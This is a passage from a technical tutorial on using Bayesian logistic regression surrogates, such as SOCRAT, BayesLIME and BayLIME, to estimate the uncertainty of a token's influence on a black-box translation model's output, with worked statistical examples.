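# Bayesian logistic regression for estimating how uncertain a token's influence on a model's output is

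## How changing the input shows which tokens matter

Bayesian logistic regression estimates how a set of yes-or-no factors changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. Machine learning researchers use it to explain single model outputs. The factors are then the input tokens (words or pieces of words), and the outcome is whether a particular token appears in the output. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) applied the method to translation and dialogue systems under the name SOCRAT, short for structured-output causal rationalizer.

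Suppose a translation system turns "Students said they looked forward to his class" into a German sentence containing the word *Unterricht*, and we want to know which English words led to it. *Unterricht* can translate "class", but so can *Klasse* and *Kurs*, and "Students" may have affected the choice. A dictionary cannot show which words influenced this system's translation of this sentence.

Often the only way to find out which tokens matter is to send the system more sentences. Microsoft's Azure translation service, one of the systems in the SOCRAT experiments, takes in text and returns text, and outsiders cannot inspect what happens in between. Such a system is called a *black-box model*. A person can also serve as one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave altered English sentences to a native German speaker, who translated them in one go, and they analysed these translations in the same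 way as those of the machines.

An altered input of this sort is a *perturbation*. For each one the investigator notes which tokens of the original survive, as a row of ones and zeros, and whether the German word of interest appears in the translation. The supplement to the SOCRAT paper lists fifteen perturbations of the sentence about the students. Here are three of them, with the rows that follow from matching their words against the original (leaving out the full stop):

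| Perturbation | Students | said | they | looked | forward | to | his | class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students said they can go to that class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Students said they tried thanks to the class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Students said they looked forward to his history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A row leaves out some of the information in its sentence. It doesn't record word order, and "class" gets a zero whatever word replaces it. The first two perturbations have identical rows, though any translator would translate them differently. So even a system that always translates the same sentence the same way can produce different outcomes for the same row, which is one reason to predict a probability instead of a definite yes or no.

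The investigator then fits a *surrogate* to these records. A surrogate is a simple model, here a regression, that approximates the black-box model near one input. Its weight for an input token is that token's *influence* on the output token.

### Logistic regression and log-odds

A logistic regression surrogate adds up one weight per surviving token and treats the sum as log-odds rather than a probability, since the sum can exceed 1 or fall below 0. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 to about 2.2, and one of 0.99 to about 4.6. Probabilities below 0.5 have negative log-odds. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log-odds z, which can be any number, to a probability between 0 and 1.

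For an output token yⱼ, SOCRAT's surrogate is

P(yⱼ appears in the translation) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ),

where φᵢ is 1 if the i-th input token survives in the perturbation and 0 if it does not, and θᵢⱼ is the influence of input token i on output token j, in log-odds.

In an invented example, the weights for *Unterricht* add up to 2, with "class" contributing 3 and all the other tokens together −1. The surrogate then gives *Unterricht* a probability of 0.88 for the full sentence and 0.27 without "class", so the odds fall by a factor of e³, about 20. The surrogate assumes that removing "class" lowers the odds by this factor whichever other words are missing, but the black-box model may well violate this assumption. The equation also has no constant term, so a perturbation that keeps none of the original tokens gets a probability of exactly one half, which is implausibly high for a word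 as specific as *Unterricht*.

Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable and gives one number for each weight. The Bayesian version starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any perturbations are observed. SOCRAT uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weights that predict the recorded outcomes well and lowers the probability of those that predict them badly, which produces the *posterior*. The posterior mean is the estimate of the token's influence, and the posterior's spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

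A *credible interval* is a range that contains the weight with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. An estimated influence of 3 with a 95% credible interval from 2.4 to 3.6 is good evidence that "class" raises the odds of *Unterricht*. If the interval were −1 to 7, the word could also have no effect or lower the odds. The 95% holds only if the prior and the surrogate are reasonable.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

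Fitting a surrogate to perturbations predates SOCRAT. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which uses the same ones and zeros. For text, LIME removes random sets of words, obtains a classifier's score for each perturbation, typically the probability of one class, and fits a linear equation to the scores by least squares. A perturbation at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/w²), where w is an adjustable width, so perturbations close to the original count most. LIME also limits the number of words with a non-zero coefficient to keep the explanation readable. KernelSHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), keeps the linear equation but changes the weighting. A perturbation that keeps k of M tokens has weight (M−1)/[C(M,k)·k·(M−k)],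 where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of M. With eight tokens, a perturbation that keeps one token or seven has weight 1/8, and one that keeps four has weight 1/160. With these weights, the regression recovers Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each token with its average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) describes a weighted linear surrogate for text that a closed model has generated. A smaller open model computes how probable that fixed text is when parts of the prompt are missing, and the regression uses those values.

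In these linear surrogates, a weight is a change in the model's score, such as a 0.2 increase in probability. The same is true of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues proposed in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). Both use Bayesian *linear* regression, and neither their weights nor their formulas apply unchanged to logistic regression. SOCRAT needs logistic regression because a translation service may return only text, in which case the regression has no score to predict, only whether each German word is present.

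### How SOCRAT works

Removing words at random, as LIME does, turns most sentences into fragments, and a translation system may behave differently on fragments than on full sentences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted perturbations that change a sentence's words but stay close to its meaning. They used a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that they trained on 10 million English sentences from a standard translation dataset. The encoder turns a sentence into the centre and spread of a bell curve in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the decoder turns any point in that space back into a sentence.

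To perturb a sentence, SOCRAT encodes it, draws random points from its bell curve and decodes each one. Training approximately ensures that nearby points decode into sentences with similar meanings, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder a small step can change the decoded sentence completely. A scaling factor, α, sets the width of the bell curve and serves the same purpose as the distance weights in LIME. A small α gives perturbations like "Students said they looked forward to his history". As α grows, the sentences become more varied and less coherent, such as "Students said attended navigate to work as deep", which appears later in the supplement's list.

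To explain translations from English into German, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew 100 perturbations of each sentence and had the black-box model translate them all. The explanations they show for a dialogue system and for an English-French translator they had deliberately biased are based on 50 perturbations. They added the original input and its output to the data so that every token occurs at least once. They rejected as naive the method of counting how often each English token occurs with each German token, and with some reason, because if "looked" and "forward" tend to disappear together, separate counts will link both words to an effect that may belong to only one. A regression on all the input tokens at once can separate the two words' effects, provided that some perturbations keep one word without the other.

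SOCRAT fits one such logistic regression for each token of the original translation. A nine-token sentence with a ten-token translation therefore yields 90 influences, each with its own uncertainty. These influences become the edges of a graph connecting input tokens to output tokens. SOCRAT then divides the graph into groups of strongly connected tokens, taking the uncertainty of the edges into account.

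Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the resulting dependencies as causal. When an investigator perturbs the input to a deterministic system, any change in the output must come from the perturbation as a whole. But a typical perturbation changes several words at once, so each word's contribution has to be estimated statistically.

### Why one number per token is not enough

How well a token's influence can be estimated depends on how much the token's presence varies across the perturbations, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give this as their reason for choosing a Bayesian regression. Of the fifteen perturbations they list for the sentence about the students, eight lack "class" but only one lacks "they". That one, the garbled sentence about navigating to work, has also lost "looked", "forward", "his" and "class", yet it is the only evidence in the list about the effect of removing "they". The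 full run had a hundred perturbations, and the fifteen listed may not be typical, but a word that the autoencoder seldom replaces will still have the same problem to a lesser degree. A regression that reports only its best estimates would not show that the estimate for "they" rests on less evidence than the estimate for "class".

The perturbations are also random, so a second run produces different data. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same news article, which a classifier had to assign to either an electronics or a cryptography discussion group. LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. When the task was to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, different runs could select different words, and many of the frequently selected words were uninformative. Someone who ran LIME only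 once on each task could not have known which explanation was stable.

Token rankings seem to become less stable as inputs get longer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), rankings by estimated Shapley value were already much less stable at 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence, and their stability generally fell further with length. The paper also warns against judging stability by the average squared difference between two sets of scores, because that difference can be tiny while the rankings disagree.

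Slack and colleagues used LIME and BayesLIME to explain one prediction on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their estimated risk of reoffending, first with 100 perturbations and then with 2,000. LIME ranked a different feature first each time. BayesLIME's credible intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. The intervals did not make that explanation more accurate, but they showed that its ranking was uncertain. At 2,000 perturbations, the intervals were narrow enough to rank the feature "Female" first.

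Using more perturbations does not remove the attribution's dependence on how the investigator makes them. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew the features that mattered near each point. At one point, LIME with its usual perturbations picked features that mattered across the whole dataset. When they drew the perturbations ten times closer to the point, LIME found the right local features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that any attribution has meaning only relative to such choices and that authors should report them. In SOCRAT, a token's influence depends on the autoencoder and the value of α as well as on the black-box model. Deleting words instead could give a different number for the same token without either number being wrong.

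### Uncertainty about the explanation and uncertainty in the model

A black-box model's uncertainty about its output is easy to confuse with an investigator's uncertainty about how much a token influences that output. A credible interval around an influence describes the investigator's uncertainty. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, explain the model's uncertainty by measuring how much the spread of its answers shrinks when someone clarifies each phrase in the input. In one example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the model is asked whether he went there to make a deposit. It may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, or because the man could be a customer or a robber and the bank could be the side of a river. Schiller and Chiaburu (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluate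 related methods called "uncertainty attributions", which divide a model's uncertainty about its prediction among the input features.

Testing more perturbed inputs can reduce uncertainty about a token's influence without making the model's output more predictable. Suppose a translation system chooses at random between *Unterricht* and *Kurs* each time it receives the original sentence. Thousands of queries could give a very precise estimate of the influence of "class" on *Unterricht*, but the next translation would be as unpredictable as before.

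The reverse case, a confident model with an unstable explanation, also occurs in practice. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran KernelSHAP five times on classifiers for tabular data such as credit records. On the largest credit dataset, with a neural network as the classifier, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, with a probability near one half, than for confident ones, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. But confident predictions also had unstable rankings, and for several kinds of classifier on the same credit dataset, their explanations were less stable than those of uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the feature scores for a confident prediction can be small and close together, so slight sampling noise is enough to reorder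 them.

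## From a prior to a posterior mean and covariance

SOCRAT fits a separate regression for each output token, so the calculation for *Unterricht* shows how all of them work. Let xₖ be the vector of ones and zeros for perturbation k, and let rₖ be 1 if *Unterricht* appears in its translation and 0 otherwise. The vector θ holds one weight per input token. The surrogate's log-odds that *Unterricht* appears are zₖ = xₖᵀθ, and the corresponding probability is pₖ = σ(zₖ).

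### The log posterior

The surrogate gives the recorded outcome a probability of pₖ if the word appeared and 1 − pₖ if it did not. In both cases the logarithm of that probability is rₖzₖ − log(1 + exp zₖ). Summing this over all perturbations gives the *log-likelihood*, which is high for weights that predict the outcomes well.

The Gaussian prior has a centre θ₀ and a precision matrix H₀, where precision is the inverse of variance. If every weight has a prior variance of 4, independently of the others, H₀ has 1/4 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, up to a constant:

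log P(θ | r) = Σₖ [rₖzₖ − log(1 + exp zₖ)] − ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH₀(θ − θ₀) + constant.

The second term is quadratic in θ because it is the logarithm of a Gaussian. In linear regression the first term is quadratic too, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian and matrix algebra gives its mean and covariance. In logistic regression the first term contains log(1 + exp z), which is not quadratic, since it is nearly flat for very negative z and nearly a straight line for large positive z. The posterior mean and covariance therefore have no exact formula, and we have to approximate them or draw samples.

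### Newton's method and the Laplace approximation

The simplest approximation finds the peak of the log posterior and measures how sharply the function bends there. The slope of log(1 + exp z) is p, so the gradient of the log posterior is

g = Xᵀ(r − p) − H₀(θ − θ₀),

where X stacks all the rows xₖ, and r and p are columns of outcomes and probabilities. For each token, Xᵀ(r − p) adds up the surprises (outcome minus predicted probability) over the perturbations that keep the token. At the peak, the gradient is zero, so these surprises exactly balance the pull of the prior.

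The slope of p is p(1 − p). Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the curvature

H = H₀ + XᵀSX,

where S is a diagonal matrix with pₖ(1 − pₖ) for each perturbation. Newton's method starts from a guess, replaces θ with θ + H⁻¹g, recomputes p, g and H, and repeats until the weights stop moving. The prior makes the log posterior bend downwards in every direction, so there is only one peak to find.

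The *Laplace approximation* then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian whose mean is the posterior's peak and whose covariance is H⁻¹. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are the variances of the weights, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of weights. An approximate 95% credible interval for a weight is its peak value plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

*A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) does the same calculation as a series of weighted least-squares fits. Each step replaces the yes-or-no outcome with an artificial number, zₖ + (rₖ − pₖ)/(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), whose variance is 1/(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). The prior adds one artificial observation for each weight. Even a token that never varied in the real data therefore has one observation constraining its weight, and the fit always has a finite answer.

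Suppose "class" remains in 60 of 100 perturbations. *Unterricht* appears in 54 of those 60 translations and in 8 of the other 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, the surrogate has only a constant and a weight for "class", and the prior is nearly flat. The odds of *Unterricht* are 54 to 6, or 9, with "class" and 8 to 32, or 0.25, without it. They differ by a factor of 36, so the weight for "class" is log 36, or 3.58. Starting from zero, Newton's method reaches 2.80 after one step, 3.46 after two and 3.58 after three.

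For this simple surrogate, the variance in H⁻¹ reduces to the sum of one over each count:

1/54 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 0.34.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.58, and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 4.7. Almost half of the variance comes from the six translations that lack *Unterricht* even though the perturbation kept "class". Because the rarest combination of token and outcome contributes most to the variance, the total number of perturbations can be a poor guide to the width of an interval.

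No single perturbation can add much information, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes predictable. With 100 perturbations, a constant term and a flat prior, a weight's standard deviation cannot be less than 0.4. It reaches 0.4 only if the token is present in half the perturbations and p is 1/2 for all of them. If the token is missing from only seven, which is about the rate for "they" in the published list of perturbations, the minimum is 0.78.

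### Separation

Sometimes an input token, or a combination of them, predicts an output token perfectly, which statisticians call *separation*. For example, a translator might copy a name from the English sentence into its translation of every perturbation that keeps the name. Gelman and colleagues describe separation as surprisingly common, especially when the factors are yes-or-no variables, as all of SOCRAT's are.

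Under separation, the likelihood has no peak. If the name survives in n perturbations and appears in all n translations, the likelihood for a single weight θ with no constant term is σ(θ)ⁿ, which rises towards 1 as θ grows. A weight of 10 fits slightly better than a weight of 8, and any larger weight fits better still, so without a prior the best estimate is infinite.

A prior makes the estimate finite, but it then also determines much of the answer. With a prior centred on zero with variance 4, the peak satisfies

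n(1 − σ(θ)) = θ/4.

After 50 perturbations, the posterior peaks at about 3.91, with a Laplace standard deviation of 0.91. After 500, it peaks at 5.83, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The interval moves up from 2.1–5.7 to 4.3–7.3 but narrows by only a sixth, whereas ten times as many perturbations would normally make it about three times narrower.

This is because each perturbation adds p(1 − p) to the precision, and that amount shrinks as the weight grows and p approaches 1. With 50 perturbations, the weight is 3.91 and each perturbation adds about 0.019, for a total of 0.96, compared with 0.25 from the prior. With 500, the weight is 5.83 and each adds only about 0.003, for a total of 1.45. Only the prior rules out very large weights, since the successes are evidence only against small ones.

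The posterior depends strongly on the prior. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 4, the same 50 successes give a peak of about 6.6 and a standard deviation of 3.6. Both analyses support the conclusion that the name has a strong positive influence, but they can't establish whether that influence is 4 or 8 on the log-odds scale. An investigator who ranks two perfectly predictive tokens by their estimated weights may be ranking them by how often each one happened to survive.

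Dropping the troublesome token from the regression would be a mistake because, as Gelman and colleagues point out, this common remedy tends to remove the strongest predictors. In an explanation, these are the tokens the investigator most wants to find.

### Weakly informative priors

Gelman and colleagues wanted a default prior that would give sensible answers without a specialist's knowledge of each dataset. Boonstra describes such a default as one that should mildly shrink the weights that the data barely determine and leave the well-supported ones alone. Gelman and colleagues started from the observation that real effects are rarely huge. Adding 5 to the log-odds turns a 1% chance into 50%, or a 50% chance into 99%, and few factors in their field of social science have a larger effect.

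"A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models" recommends a *Cauchy* prior centred on zero with a scale of 2.5 for each coefficient except the constant. This distribution puts half its probability between −2.5 and 2.5 but has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The constant gets a wider Cauchy prior, with a scale of 10. The paper also recommends shifting each yes-or-no factor so that its average is zero. If a token is kept in 60% of perturbations, its ones and zeros become 0.4 and −0.6.

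Two examples show how a prior stabilizes estimates when data are weak. In a survey of the 1964 American presidential election, none of the black respondents supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. Standard software still reported a finite coefficient for race, but the value depended only on how many iterations the program ran before it stopped. Cauchy and Gaussian priors both produced a stable estimate for 1964 and left the estimates for other elections almost unchanged. In a regression on HIV patients, adding a prior changed one coefficient from −20.99 (standard error 889) to −6.74 (standard error 1.22).

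The prior also matters when there are few observations, even without separation. In a toxicity experiment on twenty animals, it reduced the estimated effect of the dose from 10.2 ± 6.4 to 5.4 ± 2.2. Gelman and colleagues take a change of this size as a sign that the data contained little information.

It is less clear that effects above 5 are rare for tokens. Removing "class" could plausibly take *Unterricht* from a probability of 0.99 to 0.01, a change of 9.2 in log-odds. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 4, an influence at least that large, in either direction, has a probability of about four in a million. Under the recommended Cauchy, the probability is 17%. Most of the other words in the sentence may have almost no effect on *Unterricht*, and Gelman and colleagues chose the Cauchy with this kind of distribution in mind, where many values are small and a few are large. Cauchy priors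 also led to better predictions than Gaussian ones on a collection of 45 datasets, though none of these datasets involved explaining another model.

The Cauchy distribution has no mean because its heavy tails make extreme values too probable for the average to settle. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2018) examines whether the posterior has a mean under separation. The posterior mean is infinite for the name that the translator always copies, because the likelihood levels off at 1 for large weights and the posterior keeps the Cauchy's tail. Gelman and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the posterior's peak. An investigator who wants a posterior mean and covariance for every edge is safer with a Gaussian prior, or with a Student-t prior whose tails are lighter than the Cauchy's, and can rerun the analysis with a wider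 prior to see which influences change.

### Tokens that vanish together

"Looked" and "forward" form a phrase, so an autoencoder may well keep or replace them together. If it always does, their columns in X are identical. The log-odds then depend only on the sum of their weights, so the likelihood is the same for weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 10 and −7.

Let each weight have a prior variance of 4 and a mean of zero. The sum and the difference of the two weights each have a prior variance of 8. Suppose the perturbations reduce the variance of the sum to about 0.33, roughly what the counts for "class" would do. The variance of the difference stays at 8, because the perturbations contain no information about it. Since each weight is half of the sum plus or minus half of the difference, its variance is

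(0.33 + 8)/4 = 2.08,

which gives a standard deviation of 1.44. The covariance between the two weights is (0.33 − 8)/4 = −1.92, and the correlation is −0.92.

If the estimated sum were 3.4, the prior's symmetry would give each word an estimate of 1.7. Each word's 95% interval would then run from about −1.1 to 4.5 and include zero, while the interval for the phrase would run from 2.3 to 4.5. Someone looking at the words separately could conclude that neither has a clear effect, although the phrase almost certainly does. The covariance matrix contains what is needed to avoid this error, because the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. Here that is 2.08 + 2.08 − 3.84, or about 0.33.

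More perturbations of the same kind would not help, but an investigator could write a few sentences by hand that keep one word without the other, or treat "looked forward" as a single token. Gaussian priors split the estimated influence evenly between the two words only because both have the same prior. A larger prior variance for "looked" would shift most of the estimated influence to that word, without any evidence that the translator relies on it more.

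### Variational bounds and sampling

The Laplace approximation uses the posterior's shape at a single point. Jaakkola and Jordan (1997), in *A Variational Approach to Bayesian Logistic Regression Models and their Extensions*, propose a different Gaussian. They replace log σ(z) with a quadratic lower bound that equals it only at z = ±ξ. The product of likelihood and prior is then Gaussian, and its precision matrix has the same form as H, except that each p(1 − p) becomes tanh(ξ/2)/(2ξ). The algorithm alternates between computing this Gaussian and choosing, for each perturbation, the ξ that makes the bound as tight as possible.

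This replacement makes intervals too narrow. The variational quantity and p(1 − p) both equal 1/4 at log-odds of zero, but at log-odds of 4 they are 0.12 and 0.018. The method therefore greatly overstates how much information predictable outcomes carry. Minka (2001), in *Using lower bounds to approximate integrals*, also found a lower-bound method less accurate than Laplace's, though often simpler. His experiments were on mixture models, not logistic regression.

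*Pólya-Gamma sampling* avoids the approximation. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, show that a logistic likelihood is an average of Gaussian-shaped ones, each with a different random precision ω. Their sampler alternates between drawing an ωₖ for each perturbation, given the current weights, and drawing new weights, given the ωₖ. Each ωₖ comes from a Pólya-Gamma distribution, a family they constructed for this purpose. The weights come from a Gaussian with covariance V = (XᵀΩX + H₀)⁻¹ and mean V(Xᵀ(r − ½) + H₀θ₀), where Ω has the ωₖ on its diagonal. After an initial period, the draws of θ follow the true posterior, including any skew. The average value of ω for log-odds ξ is tanh(ξ/2)/(2ξ), which also appears in Jaakkola and Jordan's bound, so the variational method in effect fixes ω at its average, while the sampler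 lets it vary. The sampler needs no tuning and is still used. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection with Applications to Sleep Patterns* (2025) applies it to a more complicated model with logistic components.

Pólya-Gamma sampling is one kind of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which explores a posterior through a long chain of random draws. General-purpose MCMC needs only a way to compute the log posterior. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, for example, proposes new weights and accepts or rejects them by comparing their posterior density with that of the current weights. It works with any prior, including a Cauchy, but the user has to choose how it proposes weights. Polson and colleagues found that a carefully chosen Metropolis–Hastings sampler slightly outperformed their Pólya-Gamma sampler on simple logistic models with plenty of data, but that the Pólya-Gamma sampler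 was the most efficient in nearly all other cases.

The table below applies these methods to two of the invented cases above. Each entry gives the posterior's centre, with its standard deviation in brackets. The last row uses exact formulas for "class" and numerical integration for the name. A long run of either sampler would approach the same values.

| Method | "class": 54 of 60 with it, 8 of 40 without, flat prior | Name copied in 50 of 50, prior variance 4 |
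|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3.58 (0.58) | 3.91 (0.91) |
| Variational bound | 3.62 (0.46) | 4.00 (0.40) |
| Exact posterior | 3.71 (0.60) | 4.22 (0.98) |

For "class", the Laplace approximation is good enough for most purposes. For the name, the exact posterior has a long upper tail, because the successes make low weights very unlikely, while the prior reduces the probability of high weights only gradually. The exact 95% interval is 2.6 to 6.4, so the symmetric Laplace interval of 2.1 to 5.7 is too low. The variational standard deviation is less than half the correct value. A Gaussian approximation is most likely to mislead when, as here, some combination of token and outcome is absent or very rare.

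Sampling takes longer, though the difference should seldom matter for a regression with a dozen weights and a hundred rows. Slack and colleagues compared BayesLIME with an earlier Bayesian explainer that uses MCMC. They limited the earlier method to a single regression, which makes its model similar to BayesLIME's. Explaining one image took the earlier method 139.2 seconds and BayesLIME 20.3. They attribute the difference to BayesLIME's exact formula, which logistic regression lacks. Querying the black-box model often takes longer than the statistics. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *BayLIME* that LIME's running time on an image classifier rose in proportion to the number of perturbations, and that a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 of them.

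### SOCRAT's prior and its missing constant

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that they use a Gaussian approximation for the logarithm of the logistic function, and cite a textbook by Kevin Murphy. This could mean either the variational bound that Jaakkola helped invent twenty years earlier or the Laplace approximation. For a word that appears in every translation, the choice between them could change the reported uncertainty by a factor of more than two.

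The prior gives every weight the same mean, α, and the same precision, β, both positive. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives their values, so anyone reproducing the published influences has to guess them. The α in the supplement is a different quantity, the autoencoder's scaling factor.

If the perturbations provide little information about a token, its estimated influence stays near the prior mean α. When α is positive, the graph can therefore show a positive link without evidence for it. A prior centred on zero would leave such a link near zero. A positive α also makes the prior probability of the output word depend on sentence length. With nine tokens and α = 1, the log-odds for the full sentence start at 9, a probability of 0.9999. With α = 0.1, they start at 0.9, a probability of 0.71.

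The values of α and β also affect the weights of well-observed tokens. Setting both to 1, with a flat prior on the constant, would lower the weight for "class" from 3.58 to 2.98. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola justify their choice on the grounds that the data include the original sentence, with all its tokens. This guarantees some evidence about each weight, but a single sentence adds at most 0.25 to a weight's precision. Estimating a token's influence also requires perturbations that lack the token.

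Because SOCRAT's equation has no constant, the weights of other tokens must represent how often the output word appears when the tokens that matter are missing. Suppose the regression has a flat prior and only two tokens, "they", which is kept in all 100 perturbations, and "class", which has the counts given earlier. Then "they" acts as the constant and gets a weight of −1.39, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to −0.6. The interval excludes zero and seems to show that "they" suppresses *Unterricht*, although no perturbation removed "they".

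If "class" were the only token in the regression, the missing constant would distort the weight of "class". The surrogate would have to give *Unterricht* a probability of one half whenever "class" is absent, regardless of what the translations contain. The 40 perturbations without "class" would then have no effect on the estimated weight, which would be log 9, or 2.20, instead of 3.58.

The investigator can fix both problems by adding a constant with a wide prior and centring the ones and zeros, as Gelman and colleagues recommend. The column for "they" would then be all zeros, so the posterior for its weight would equal the prior. With a prior mean of zero, the result would correctly show a wide interval around no effect.

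### The linear formulas of BayLIME and BayesLIME

BayLIME, like LIME, fits the black-box model's scores. It assumes that they scatter around a linear equation with Gaussian errors. A Gaussian prior on the weights then leads to an exactly Gaussian posterior, without Newton steps or sampling. For n perturbations and prior precision λ, the posterior precision matrix is

λI + τXᵀWX,

where I is the identity matrix, τ is the precision of the errors, and W contains LIME's distance weights. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the prior mean μ₀ and the ordinary LIME-style estimate from the data.

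For one token, with the same distance weight w for every perturbation, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data estimate. If m perturbations keep the token, the prior mean's share of that average is λ/(λ + τwm) and the data estimate has the rest. With λ = 20, τw = 1 and m = 60, the prior mean's share is a quarter, so a prior mean of 0.1 and a data estimate of 0.3 give a posterior mean of 0.25, in units of the score rather than log-odds. Zhao and colleagues interpret λ as the number of observations that the prior is worth.

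BayLIME has three versions. Without prior knowledge, it sets the prior mean to zero and estimates λ and τ from the data. If the user can supply the prior mean and λ, it estimates only τ. In the fully informative version, the user supplies all three. The prior mean might come from explanations of similar inputs or from a different explanation method. Because the prior mean does not depend on the random perturbations, giving it more weight makes repeated explanations more alike, whether or not the prior is correct.

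Logistic regression has no such fixed ratio between the weight of the prior and the weight of an observation. In linear regression with known λ and τ, the posterior precision doesn't depend on the outcomes, and ten times as many comparable perturbations contribute ten times as much precision. In the logistic example of the name that the translator always copied, ten times as many perturbations contributed only 1.5 times as much. Separation also isn't a problem for linear regression. Tokens that are always removed together cause the same trouble in both models, because they produce duplicate columns in X.

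BayesLIME treats the variance of the errors as unknown. Its weights have a prior Normal(0, σ²I), and σ² has a prior of its own, which Slack and colleagues make almost uninformative. Given σ², the posterior for the weights is Normal(φ̂, Vσ²), where

V = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VXᵀWf,

and f is the column of scores. The estimate φ̂ is the one that their version of LIME would give with the same distance weights, so the Bayesian treatment adds intervals without moving the centre.

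BayesLIME removes the unknown σ² by averaging over its plausible values. Each weight then follows a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom, centred on φ̂ᵢ, with a squared scale of Vᵢᵢs². The term s² is essentially the average squared gap between the scores and the linear fit, weighted by distance, plus a small term from the prior. With 100 perturbations, the Student-t is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian.

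Slack and colleagues use this result to estimate how many perturbations an explanation needs. If each token survives with probability one half, a weight's variance is approximately 4s²/(w̄n), where w̄ is the average distance weight. For a 95% interval of plus or minus B, the required total is therefore

n = 4s²/(w̄(B/1.96)²).

With s² = 0.04, w̄ = 0.5 and B = 0.05, the formula gives about 490 perturbations. An investigator who had already run 200 would need another 290. It would be badly wrong for a logistic weight under separation, where the interval hardly narrows.

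Perfect dependence on a token narrows the interval in linear regression but leaves it wide in logistic regression. If a token raises a classifier's score by exactly 0.9 every time and nothing else matters, BayesLIME's linear surrogate fits with almost no error, so its interval quickly becomes narrow. If a token makes a word appear every time, the logistic interval stays wide, because it takes hundreds of perturbations to tell a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999 when each outcome is only yes or no.

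The linear model's error variance also includes any mismatch between the surrogate and the black-box model, so a poor fit makes BayesLIME's intervals wider. SOCRAT's logistic regression has no separate error variance. If the surrogate predicts a probability p, the outcome's variance must be p(1 − p). The formula for H stays the same even if the surrogate is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights would match the black-box model.

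## Showing uncertain influences as edges in a graph

SOCRAT's regressions give every pair of input and output tokens a posterior mean and a standard deviation. We can draw these pairs as a *bipartite graph*, a network with two sets of nodes, here the input tokens and the output tokens, in which every line, or *edge*, connects a node in one set to a node in the other. The edge between input token i and output token j has a mean θᵢⱼ, which is its edge strength, and a half-width θ̂ᵢⱼ, so its interval is θᵢⱼ ± θ̂ᵢⱼ. With 95% intervals, the edge from "class" to *Unterricht* in the earlier example would be 3.58 ± 1.14.

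Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not specify how many standard deviations their half-widths cover, and they leave the half-widths out of their drawings. Thicker lines show higher means, and some figures add a heatmap of the same means. SOCRAT uses the uncertainty only in the next step, when it divides the graph into groups. Most sentences require a step like this because even a nine-token sentence can produce 90 edges, which is too many to read.

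### Dividing the graph

The investigator chooses the number of groups and the smallest and largest number of input and output tokens that a group may contain. Each token goes into exactly one group. If the two ends of an edge are in different groups, the division *cuts* that edge, and the explanation omits it. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 for a cut edge and 0 for the others. Ignoring uncertainty, the best division is the one with the lowest *cut cost*,

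Σ θᵢⱼyᵢⱼ,

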